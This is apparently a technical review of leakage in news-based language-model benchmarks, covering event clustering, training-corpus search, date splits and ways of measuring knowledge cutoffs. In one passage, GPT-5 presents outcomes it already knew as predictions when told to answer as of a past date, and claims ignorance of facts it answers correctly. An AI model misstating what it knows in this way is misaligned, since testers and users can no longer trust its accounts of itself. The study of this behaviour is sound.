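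Metales and colleagues treated a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its quotations and **named entities** (the people, organizations, places, dates and amounts it mentions) were missing from the earlier report. The test identified 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. TF-IDF, a simpler method that compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight, ranked rewrites above independent reports about as reliably.

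The entity test caught only 11 of the 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, since journalists tend to add new names and figures. The test also could not distinguish independent reports of the same event from reports of different events, because the median share of new material was 0.68 for both.

Matching articles by date and shared entities still pairs many reports of different events. In their first search for independent reports, Metales and colleagues paired articles that different outlets had published within a day of each other and that shared more than three names, numbers or other details. They checked 40 of these pairs by hand, and 21 described different events. In the later set, which also required similar titles, 40 of 225 pairs described different events.

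The table applies each method to three reports that a builder might compare with the agency story about Ruiz. The last column describes a different event involving the same ministry and bank.

| Method | A rewrite of the agency story | The financial paper's own account | Next day: the ministry names a deputy governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shingles | Misses it | Usually misses it | Leaves it out, unless the pages share standard text |
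| Embeddings | Usually find it | Usually find it | May include it by mistake |
| Shared entities | Find it if it keeps the names | May miss it if it adds many names | May include it by mistake |

### Grouping reports within a benchmark

No single measure does the whole job, so a sensible procedure uses cheap measures to collect candidates and then makes a separate judgement about each pair. *NTS-CoT* (2026), which describes a system for building news timelines, takes this approach. For each new article summary, the system retrieves similar ones and asks a language model whether each pair describes the same event. A benchmark builder can adapt it as follows:

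1. Delete lines that occur in many articles, such as login notices.
2. Link near-copies with MinHash and set aside all but one article from each chain.
3. For each remaining article, collect the articles with the closest embeddings and those that share its main names. Limit both searches to a suitable range of dates.
4. Have a person or a language model judge whether each candidate pair describes the same event, using a written definition.
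5. Join the matching pairs into event clusters and put the near-copies back.
6. Read a sample of the clusters and all of the largest ones, since one wrong link can merge two events.

The fourth step can start from the definition in *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which examines news about the US central bank. Its instructions to a language model define two articles as covering the same event if the actors, action and timing match, not if the articles merely have a similar topic.

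The instructions also treat commentary on an event as a separate event, which would be a mistake when looking for leaks. A column about Ruiz's appointment reveals the answer just as the first report does. The builder should also check whether each article mentions the event or its outcome, and keep any that does in the event's cluster.

Some benchmarks start from a list of events instead of a collection of articles. Their builders can use the method in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025), which is to describe each event by what happened, where and when, and then look for articles that match.

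*Automated Identification of Competing Narratives in Political Discourse on Social Media* (2026) combines similarity of meaning with closeness in time, because meaning alone can merge similar but distinct discussions. That study used tweets, but recurring news, such as monthly interest-rate decisions, poses the same problem. A narrow range of dates keeps July's decision apart from June's but misses later reports that mention June's decision.

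Later reports of the same event are common. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) grouped company news by stock, subject, date and embedding, and classed 55% of the articles as follow-ups to a story already running. It allowed follow-ups for up to 90 days for stories about mergers and lawsuits, but only two days for commentary. A benchmark builder can likewise set the date range of a search by type of event. In the Ruiz case, even a 90-day range would miss the review of the year published in December, so the builder should also search for her name together with the job title, with no end date.

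### How many reports one event can have

*A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and colleagues, 2020) shows how large event clusters can be. The portal lists each day's news in short summaries, and its editors link an average of 1.2 articles to each. To find more, the researchers trained a classifier to match articles to summaries by TF-IDF and shared entities, and ran it on articles in Common Crawl's news archive published within a day of the event.

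This produced 2.39 million articles for 10,200 events, an average of 234.5 per event. The median was 78, and one event had 8,411. *LiveNewsBench*, which draws on the same Wikipedia list, gathers an average of only 5.3 articles per event. That may be enough to write a question, but it leaves out many of the reports a model could have learned the answer from.

The researchers checked 350 of the added articles by hand and found that 52% focused on the matched event, 30% mentioned it while focusing on something else, and 18% did not mention it. Articles that only mention an event can still give away its outcome. If 82% of the articles at least mention their event, the average falls to about 190.

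The search also missed some reports. The classifier found 74% of the correct articles in a test on those that Wikipedia's editors had linked. The one-day limit also excluded later follow-ups. The portal covers events of international interest, so these numbers are too high for a typical local appointment.

### Searching a training corpus

Some developers publish their training data, so testers can search it for reports of an event. The usual decontamination check looks for the wording of the test. The developers of an open model family described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, split each benchmark item into its question, answer and any passage, then searched their training data for matching runs of eight tokens. They acknowledge that this cannot find paraphrased or translated items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) gives the same warning about translation. Spiesberger and colleagues identified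 reworded duplicates and found that standard methods removed few of them.

For news questions, the search should look for the answer together with the event rather than for the question itself, which cannot be in the training data if it was written after that data ended.

An exact-match index makes such a search possible. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one built on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Ana Ruiz" are next to each other in the list, so the program can find and count them without reading the whole corpus. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. According to the user guide, *API Endpoint*, infini-gram's public service also covers the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo 2 32B, an open model.

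The service can search for phrases that occur near each other. A suitable query for the Ruiz question would be:

`Ana Ruiz AND central bank governor OR governor of the central bank`

The program applies OR before AND, so this finds Ruiz's name near either form of the job title. The tester then needs to read the matching documents, because a preview that calls her the favourite would match too. A yes-or-no question needs a search phrase that states the outcome, such as "appointed Ana Ruiz". If the correct answer is "no", searching for what happened instead, such as a rival's appointment, usually works better, because few articles report that something did not happen.

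A count of zero does not prove that the corpus has no report, for several reasons:

- By default, the phrases must be within 100 tokens of each other. The tester can raise this to 1,000, but an article may still mention them further apart.
- If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the program checks only a random sample of the documents that contain it, and it can return zero even when the two phrases do occur together. The tester can raise this limit to 500,000 and use rarer phrases, such as the bank's full name.
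- Capital letters and leading spaces affect the count, as *Counting Clues* (2025) notes, and an OR group can have at most four alternatives.
- Reports may use wording that the tester did not think of, or another language.

To find out how much a search misses, the tester can run the same kind of query for a few dozen older events whose reports are known to be in the corpus.

A newer index covers more text but is less suited to this task. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed index that makes 46 terabytes of text searchable, including Common Crawl's crawls from January to March 2025. The index finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, and searching for two phrases together is too slow to be practical. A tester can instead search for a single phrase that contains both the answer and the event, such as "central bank governor Ana Ruiz", or retrieve the documents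 that contain a rare name and then filter them.

Xu, Liu and colleagues used their index to search for questions from 24 ordinary benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred in the corpus. Among the contaminated questions in one early 2025 crawl, 58% appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, 6.2% with the answer in ordinary prose, and 30.2% without the answer. Finding a question's wording in a corpus is therefore not enough to show that the answer was available there.

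### When the training data are closed

Most leading developers do not let outsiders search their training data, so a tester can search public crawls as a stand-in, since both OpenAI and Anthropic list Common Crawl among their sources. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* explains how to query one of its early 2025 crawls, and the news archive behind *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* runs to April 2026. An index cannot include reports published after its data was collected, so a crawl from early 2025 cannot help with an appointment made in 2026.

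A match in a public crawl shows that a crawler could reach a report of the outcome by the date of the crawl, but not that the developer kept the page or that the model retained its content. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because developers also use their own crawlers and buy material from partners.

The safest course is to treat an event as exposed if any outlet reported its outcome before the model's training cutoff, whether or not the report appears in a public crawl. The event cluster helps the tester apply this rule, because even a near-copy may be dated earlier than the article the builder chose.

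## Splitting news data by date and by event

After grouping the reports of each event, a benchmark builder still has to divide the articles between the training and test sets. Builders who train their own model choose both sets, but those who test a commercial model choose only the test articles, because the developer has already picked the training data. In that case, the training cutoff separates the two sets.

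### Four ways to divide the same reports

Suppose the builder has four reports of Ruiz's appointment: the agency story from 3 June, a reprint from 4 June, the magazine profile from 7 June and the December review of the year. The training period ends on 5 June.

| Design | Training set | Test set | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with 80% of articles for training | Usually three or four reports | Usually one or none | A test report nearly always has a companion in training |
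| By date | Agency story and reprint | Profile and review | The training reports answer a question written from the profile |
| By event cluster, assigning clusters at random | All four or none | None or all four | Training may include later news, such as a July article that calls Ruiz "the governor" |
| By date, with a two-week gap | Agency story and reprint | Review | The review repeats the outcome |

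When a random split assigns 20% of reports to the test set and an event has four reports, a test report has no match in training only if the other three are also in the test set. The probability of that is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the training set contains at least one other report of the same event 99.2% of the time. For an event with dozens of reports, this overlap is practically certain.

When news data is split by date, any event still being covered at the boundary can have reports in both the training and test sets. Suppose events happen at a steady rate and each is covered for exactly a week. A test set that covers the 30 days after the boundary then contains reports of 37 days' worth of events, because coverage of events from the last seven days of the training period continues into the test period. About 19% of the test set's events (7 out of 37) also have reports in training. If the test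 set covers a year, the share is only about 2%. Benchmarks that use only the first few weeks of news after a cutoff are therefore the most affected by this overlap.

Assigning whole clusters at random keeps reports of the same event together but mixes up the dates. That may be acceptable in a summarization test, but it spoils a forecasting test because training articles from July can reveal what happened in June. Leaving a gap between the training and test periods removes the coverage from just after the boundary but not the follow-ups that appear months later, so no single design is enough for a forecasting test.

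### What a language model gains from the test period

In the 2021 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the older model, which had no training text from the test period, had a perplexity 6% to 16% worse than the comparison model's. The researchers had removed near-copies with MinHash and left a three-month gap between the older model's training text and the test. They used those months only for validation (checking and tuning the model).

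These models had 287 million parameters, far fewer than current models, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate results for current ones. The percentages also combine the effects of event overlap and general change in the news.

The gap between the models widened over the two test years. The comparison model had the same number of training articles from every test month, so the help it got from reports of the same events should have stayed roughly constant. The widening therefore probably reflects general changes in the news that built up over time.

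Other results fit either explanation. The older model fell behind the comparison model fastest on names and numbers. Its perplexity on the smaller collection was 22 for all words, but 110 for 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok". The comparison model could have learned "Novichok" from a report of the same poisoning or from an article months later about its consequences.

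A third model could separate the two effects. Its training set would include articles from the test period, excluding reports of any event that a test article describes. The difference in performance between this model and the comparison model would measure the effect of event overlap, and the difference between it and the older model would measure general change.

### Rumours

Experiments with classifiers come closer to isolating events. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) compared splits on four collections of social media posts used to test rumour detectors, which label each post as a rumour or not. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are rumours with the share of rumours that are flagged, on a scale up to 100.

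The PHEME collection contains 5,802 tweets about nine breaking-news events. The researchers further trained BERT, a small language model, on the labelled posts. It scored 84.8 under a random split and 73.7 when trained on the earliest 70% of posts and tested on the latest 20%. When they held out one whole event at a time, it averaged 70.7, but the results varied enough that the difference from the date split may be due to chance. On Twitter 15, a much smaller collection, the score fell from 87.9 under the random split to 52.9 under the date split, about what guessing would achieve.

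The researchers also counted the test posts that differed from a training post by only two or three words. These near-copies made up at least 14% of the test posts in every collection under random splits, and at most 7% under date splits. BERT labelled most of them correctly, which suggests that they inflate the scores. The published counts make it possible to recalculate BERT's accuracy without them:

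| Collection | Random split, all posts | Random split, no near-copies | Date split, all posts | Date split, no near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 91.9% | 89.5% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| Twitter 16 | 94.0% | 93.0% | 58.5% | 57.9% |
| PHEME | 87.1% | 86.1% | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| Weibo | 93.0% | 92.4% | 89.4% | 89.7% |

Leaving out the near-copies lowers accuracy under the random split by at most 2.4 percentage points, so most of the difference between the splits remains. The rest could come from differently worded posts about the same rumours, or from changes over time in what people post about.

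In a follow-up experiment, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) also ran the split backwards, training detectors on the newest posts and testing them on the oldest (*Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*). Every detector that used the text of the posts still scored below its result on a random split, which suggests that the unfamiliarity of future rumours is not the only difficulty. On Weibo 20, a collection of Chinese posts, BERT's accuracy was 92.0% with a random split, 89.8% backwards and 73.8% forwards. On Twitter 15, it was 61.5% with a random split and about 37% in either direction.

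In all five collections, the random split produced the greatest vocabulary overlap between training and test posts and the highest accuracy for BERT. When the researchers removed the posts' text and gave the detectors only comments and user details, random splits no longer had a consistent advantage. These results suggest that the detectors benefited from having similar posts in the training and test sets. The results do not show how many of those posts concerned the same event, because the collections do not group posts by event.

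### Stock-market news

*Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (Xue, Guesmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit of 49,799 financial news articles. The classifiers predicted from an article whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next trading day. The researchers scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

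With one exception, random splits gave scores 1.1 to 6.5 times as high as date splits. The ratios are high partly because the scores under date splits were close to zero. The 6.5 comes from scores of 0.076 under a random split and 0.012 under a date split, both too low to be much use to an investor. Xue and colleagues recommend looking at the difference between the scores instead. For FinBERT, a language model for financial text that they trained further on these articles, the scores were 0.112 under a random split and 0.064 under a date split, on test sets of equal size.

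The audit attributes the inflation to near-duplicates, overlapping periods of share-price movement and memorized market conditions, but its main comparison does not separate these. Two reports of the same announcement will usually have the same label, because the same price movement determines both labels. Many articles about unrelated companies will also share a label during a general rise in the market. The audit is good evidence against random splits, but it doesn't show how much of the inflation comes from shared events.

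Not every kind of event showed inflated scores. For 1,886 articles about mergers and acquisitions, the random split gave a lower score than the date split. Xue and colleagues take this to suggest a real signal that held up over the few months they tested.

### Counting overlap is not measuring inflation

Random splits are still common in published news datasets. *Naver-News-KO* (Kim, 2026) describes 27,400 Korean articles with summaries, all from 1 to 10 July 2022. Kim split them at random. Of the 2,740 test articles, 16.8% have a title nearly identical to one in the training set, and 11.9% share their first 200 characters with a training article. Three news agencies supplied about a quarter of the collection, and other outlets routinely reprint their stories.

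Kim describes these rates as upper bounds on leakage. That may be true for copied text, since articles with similar titles can differ. But the rates probably underestimate how many events are shared, because neither check can detect a rewrite with a new headline and first paragraph.

High overlap does not always inflate scores by much. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a widely used collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles. In a random split of the uncleaned collection, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Yet removing duplicates lowered a simple classifier's F1 by only 0.7 points, from 99.35 to 98.65.

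House style alone was almost enough to tell the real articles from the fake ones, because all the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. The classifier therefore didn't need the duplicates. A date split hardly changed the results either, because the styles stayed the same. Performance dropped clearly only when Verma trained and tested on different topics. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, then fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475.

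### When the date made no clear difference

Zhou and colleagues also found that the outlet mattered more than the date. RoBERTa, another small language model, classified articles as reliable or unreliable with 96.9% accuracy under a random split, but accuracy averaged 80.4%, with wide variation between splits, when the test articles came from outlets absent from training. The model had largely learned to recognize outlets. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that the labels no longer indicated reliability, it still reached 95.0% under a random split.

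They then took models trained on articles from 2018 and tested them on each month of 2019. Accuracy did not clearly fall as the time gap grew. They suggest that the models may not have memorized particular events, or that memorizing them may not have helped because reliable and unreliable outlets often cover the same events.

The second explanation matters most for choosing a split. The labels in this collection are assigned to outlets, so a model could not use its memory of the trade accord with Canada and Mexico to predict whether a new article about it came from a reliable source. In a news-question benchmark, however, every correct report of Ruiz's appointment gives the same answer. Rumour collections are more like news-question benchmarks, since posts that repeat the same rumour usually have the same label.

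The design could also have missed an effect of event overlap. Every test month came after the training period, so no test month had many reports of events that were also covered in the training data. If overlap helps mainly within a few days of an event, most of its benefit would have disappeared before the first comparison. The experiment shows that these models did not become noticeably worse over a year, but it does not show whether overlap improved their results. Zhou and colleagues warn that more powerful models might memorize events, and they recommend splitting by both date and outlet.

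### A procedure for splitting

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, recommend putting all posts about an event in the same set and always testing on later data than the model trained on. They point out that people may discuss a company's results for two or three days, and that the later posts describe how the market reacted. News of a merger can continue for months. A builder can combine their advice with a gap and a final check:

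1. Group all the articles into event clusters before splitting them.
2. Date each cluster by its earliest report that states the outcome.
3. If that date falls in the training period, remove the event's later reports from the test set.
4. If it falls in the test period, decide what to do with any previews published before the boundary. A forecasting test can leave them in the training set as fair evidence. A classification test should keep the whole cluster on one side.
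5. Leave a gap after the training period and drop events whose outcomes became known during it.
6. Compare the remaining test articles with training articles from before the boundary, and read the most similar pairs.
7. Report how many articles each step removed.

Someone testing a commercial model cannot change its training set or check articles against it, so they must rely mainly on the dates in steps 2, 3 and 5.

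Some articles belong to two clusters. A July article about an interest-rate decision may also mention Ruiz's appointment. The builder should not merge the two events just because one article mentions both, since a few such articles could join a year of central bank news into one cluster. The article can stay in the test set as a source for questions about the July decision, but not about the appointment.

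The builder can also use the clusters to choose the length of the gap, by counting the days between the first report of each event's outcome and each later one, then choosing a gap that covers most of these intervals. The right length depends on the type of event, as does the date range of a search. The check in step 6 is meant to catch what the gap misses.

### A worked case and its cost

*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) uses a version of this procedure to test whether language models can trade on company news. The training articles date from 2010 through 2023, and the test articles from June 2024 to January 2026. Articles from the gap between these periods form the validation set.

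The gap also separates the test period from what the models learned before Kirtac trained them further. The test begins after both the latest training cutoff Meta disclosed for its Llama 3 models (December 2023) and their release (April 2024).

Kirtac then audited the boundaries between the sets by comparing each validation or test article with articles about the same company from an earlier set and the preceding 20 trading days (about four weeks). If the cosine similarity between two articles was above 0.80, Kirtac either assigned the later one to the earlier event's cluster or removed it.

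Because the gap is almost five months long, no test article can match a training article within 20 trading days. The rule works only at the boundaries between training and validation and between validation and test. At the second boundary, it can affect only articles from the first 20 of the test period's roughly 420 trading days. It does not cover a merger that a company announced in December 2023 and completed the following July.

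The 0.80 threshold is not standard either. Cosine similarities depend on how a program turns text into numbers, so a builder should choose a threshold by checking pairs of articles by hand. In the Ruiz case, a long profile might fall below 0.80 even though it states the outcome, and the December review would fall outside the 20 days. A builder would need the event cluster to catch these two articles.

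Kirtac's sample shrank considerably before the split:

| Step | News items left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| All US company news, January 2010 to January 2026 | 3,129,924 | |
| Keep items about a single company | 1,985,135 | 36.6% |
| Remove items similar to one about the same company in the previous five trading days | 1,122,475 | 43.5% |
| Keep items about shares that are easy enough to trade | 973,481 | 13.3% |

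The five-day filter uses the same 0.80 threshold as the boundary audit, but it removes repeated stories throughout the collection, so its 43.5% loss does not measure how much data is lost by separating training from test. The table of losses does not list the boundary audit. Kirtac used the 81,317 items in the gap, or 8.4% of the final sample, for validation.

A benchmark builder who doesn't need a validation set loses all the articles in the gap. A four-week gap removes about 15% of the articles from a benchmark that covers six months of news at a steady rate. Short collections may have too few articles to allow a gap. In Kim's ten-day collection, a gap over 4 and 5 July would remove nearly half of the articles.

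Removing every event with earlier coverage also biases the remaining articles toward short events, because it takes out trials, wars and merger negotiations. A benchmark builder can keep some of the long stories by treating each development as a separate event and asking only about those that happened after the gap, such as the final vote on a merger announced months earlier.

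## Working out when a model's knowledge ends

Testers of commercial models rely mainly on the training cutoff that developers publish. As Paleka and colleagues point out, developers publish this date to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, not for testing.

### What a published cutoff leaves out

A stated cutoff may cover only pre-training. Post-training can use newer material, such as users' ratings of answers, which may contain a small amount of later news. News can also reach a model through its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's message. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly gave the date of Donald Trump's inauguration, 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testers can usually avoid this by using the developer's API with their own system prompt.

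Some developers publish more than one cutoff date for the same model. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the published dates for ten models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. A test that starts in March 2025 would look safe by the earlier date, but its first five months would fall within the training period. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that coverage of some subjects ends in January 2025. Li and colleagues found no published cutoff for the four Qwen models they tested.

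Asking the model for its cutoff is an unreliable alternative. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gives its cutoff as October 2023, which matches OpenAI's documentation. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they told it in a system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November.

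The model may therefore have learned about events after its stated cutoff and held the answer back. But the researchers cannot confirm a leak. In October, news outlets were already discussing a November visit, so the model could have guessed the most likely date.

### Measuring by perplexity

Researchers can measure a model's *effective cutoff*, the date at which its knowledge of a given kind of source appears to end. Cheng, Marone and colleagues did this in *Dated Data* (2024) by comparing a model's perplexity on text from different months.

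For Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. They treated the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff, because a model should best predict the version closest to its training text. For example, if a page about Ruiz's bank named her predecessor until 3 June, a model trained mostly on copies from May would assign her predecessor's name a higher probability than hers.

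News articles do not have monthly versions, so the researchers used a different set of 500 *New York Times* articles for each month between January 2016 and July 2020. They looked for when perplexity began to rise, which was early 2020 for every model they tested this way, in line with its stated cutoff.

The Wikipedia results were less consistent. Three models trained on the Pile dataset had their lowest perplexity on text from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. But the RedPajama model had its lowest perplexity on text from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

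The researchers searched the training data for the reasons and found two:

- **Old text in new crawls.** A crawl from 2023 can contain versions of Wikipedia pages that date back to 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.
- **Undetected near-copies.** Deduplication missed many old versions that differed only slightly. The developers of another model, FalconRW, had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its pages on other sites remained. That model's lowest perplexity came around January 2020, three years before its crawls ended.

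These were small open models by current standards, but the study shows why an early effective cutoff does not make later events safe to test. The month of lowest perplexity reflects the versions most common in the training data, but a tester needs to know the latest news the model could have learned. The method also requires the model's probabilities for each token, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models.

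### Measuring by questions

Testers can estimate when a closed model's knowledge ends by asking it about dated facts. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, choosing ones whose answers would have been hard to predict. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates when its average score dropped.

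Many models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but does not account for the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have added a limited amount of newer data to an older base. Refusals make low scores harder to interpret, because a model trained to decline questions about recent events scores as low as one that lacks the knowledge to answer them.

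*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' measured knowledge with what they claim to know. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. One task asks a model to choose the correct value from three or four options. Another offers each value twice, once with a statement that the model knows the answer and once with an admission that it is guessing.

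To measure accuracy, the researchers left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also weighted the three possible interest-rate outcomes equally, so that always choosing "unchanged" would not score well. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts. The researchers define the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, is still above the midpoint between 27% and its average for 2015 to 2020. A model that averaged 77% in those years would have a threshold of 52%, so it could still score well above chance after that quarter.

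| Model | Measured knowledge ends | Claims of knowledge end | Cutoff the model gives | Cutoff the developer gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

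GPT-5's dates agreed closely, but its claims about which facts it knew were unreliable. It answered 76% of the facts correctly while claiming to know only 38%, and it was right about 61% of those it said it did not know. Among facts from before its knowledge ended, it was right about 75% of those it said it did not know. Dropping questions whose answers a model claims to know would therefore leave many leaked answers in a backtest. Two small Qwen models, by contrast, claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but answered only 36% or 37% correctly.

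When told to answer as of a past date, GPT-5 still gave outcomes it already knew but labelled them as predictions. The instruction reduced its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%.

### Why measured cutoffs disagree

Qian and colleagues conclude that developers' stated cutoffs are generally later than the measured end of knowledge, but this does not hold for news. Pęzik and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's last drop in score came in September 2023, more than two years after FinDendro's date. The model averaged 1.41 out of 2 on news events up to February 2023. A tester who used FinDendro's date would assume the model did not know about events from 2022, when it could answer many questions about them. On average, ten outlets had covered each story in LLMLagBench, and such stories are probably easier to learn than a company's share price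 in a particular month.

Even on financial facts, a model's knowledge can extend past its stated cutoff. Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. The boundary was June 2026 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI states cutoffs of 16 February for Sol and 30 April for Astra. On the fitted curves, both models' accuracy for May was still above the low level, which suggests they had some knowledge of that month.

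The estimate for Astra is more reliable than the one for Sol. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions, Astra's boundary almost always stayed in June, while Sol's ranged from March to June. Accuracy after the boundary can still be above chance, so a model may have learned some facts from after its boundary.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them to recall the direction of past market movements. For five of the seven models with official cutoff dates, the measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the stated one. One matched exactly, and one was a month later.

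These disagreements suggest that testers should be cautious and use the later of the stated and measured cutoffs as the boundary. Even when the measured cutoff is earlier, the model may still know about prominent events or other kinds of facts from after it.

### Why the last months are thin

Reports of an event accumulate over months, so a model has fewer to learn from when the event happened just before its cutoff. Suppose an appointment gets 60 reports in its first week, 20 more in the rest of the month and another 20 over the next half-year. A model could train on all 100 if the appointment happened a year before its cutoff, but on at most 60 if the appointment happened a week before.

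The measured declines fit this account. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell from October 2025 until June 2026, the month of the model's stated cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy began to fall about three months before its stated cutoff. Harder questions explain little of the decline. Sol scored 47 percentage points lower in the last four months of its test window than in the first four, while older models that could not have known any of the answers dropped by only 3 points. But the developers' choice of sources could also have contributed to the declines.

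A model's knowledge of the final months before its cutoff is uneven as well as thin. Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell to its low level in March 2026 on questions about market movements, in June on industries and in August on economic policy. A model may know about an election from the week before its cutoff but not a local appointment from three months earlier. Low average accuracy in the final months therefore doesn't justify including them in a test, and the gradual decline complicates any comparison of scores before and after the cutoff.

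### Choosing a boundary

A tester can start the test period at the model's stated cutoff, a few months later, or at its release date. The table shows what each choice would mean for a test of GPT-6 Astra that uses events up to 30 November 2026.

| Boundary | Date | Months of events left | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | 30 April | 7 | Measured knowledge extends into May |
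| Three months later | 30 July | 4 | Some training data may date from as late as 6 August |
| Release date | 3 September | Almost 3 | News in system prompts, or changes to the model |

The release date is the safest cutoff to use, because a finished model cannot have trained on later news. Paleka and colleagues note that most developers do not change a named version after releasing it. Pęzik and colleagues consider the date less reliable for models available only through a developer's service, so testers should record the exact version and the day they ran the test. The drawback of using the release date is that testers must wait for new events to ask about.

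Paleka and colleagues suggest a margin of a few months, but the evidence doesn't support one particular length. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured knowledge had not quite reached the low level by 16 May, three months after its stated cutoff. A margin should at least start from the latest date in the developer's documents. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is July 2025, and adding three months puts the boundary after the model's release on 15 October.

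Adding a margin after the cutoff is most useful when a model was released long after that cutoff. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B, which it released in December 2024. With a three-month margin, a benchmark can include about eight months of events that it would exclude if it used only events after the release date.

In the Ruiz case, coverage of the appointment began before the stated cutoff of 5 June and continued until December. Suppose the developer released the model on 20 September. The next table applies the three boundaries to the appointment and to some of the bank's later interest-rate decisions.

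| Subject of the question | Answer known | Stated cutoff, 5 June | Three months later, 5 September | Release date, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz's appointment | 3 June | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| July rate decision | 9 July | Keep | Exclude | Exclude |
| September rate decision | 10 September | Keep | Keep | Exclude |
| October rate decision | 8 October | Keep | Keep | Keep |

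All three boundaries exclude the appointment from the test if the tester dates it by the announcement rather than by a later report, such as the December review. The July decision is the doubtful case because the stated cutoff allows it into the test, but post-training could have added a report of it to the model's training data.

To compare several models on the same questions, a tester has to use the latest knowledge cutoff among them. This can rule out many questions, since the measured cutoffs of 12 models in Jia's study spanned 22 months. Giving each model its own test period keeps more questions, but then one model may score higher only because its period was easier.

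## Writing test questions from news articles

After choosing a boundary, a tester needs questions about later events. Many benchmark builders now have language models write these questions from news articles, after the events happen. A question written this way can reveal its answer through its wording, its date or the fact that someone chose to ask it.

### From article to question

Dai and colleagues call their backtest Daily Oracle. They take six articles a day from five US outlets. They pick three at random and three from the day's biggest stories, which a program finds by grouping articles that use similar words. Suppose the magazine profile of Ana Ruiz from 7 June were one of the six. It would go through four steps:

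1. **Summary.** A language model summarizes the article and drops it if it does not report a new event.
2. **Questions.** A stronger model writes two true-or-false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and two multiple-choice questions.
3. **Wrong options.** The model adds three false options to each multiple-choice question.
4. **Filtering.** A model awards 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven criteria. One is whether the question reveals later information, and another is whether anyone could have answered it before the article came out. A question needs 13 of the 14 points.

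Six articles can yield 24 questions, and an average of 17.2 a day enter the benchmark. A question that loses one point on any criterion still meets the threshold, so a question about Ruiz's appointment could pass even if it lost a point because its answer might already have been available on 3 June.

It is also hard to judge whether anyone could have answered a question earlier. Four people scored 60 questions, and on this criterion they agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa can be low because nearly every question gets the same score, but the model also matched the people's combined judgement on only 83% of questions, compared with an average of 90% across all seven criteria. A single article is poor evidence because the answer depends on what other outlets had already published.

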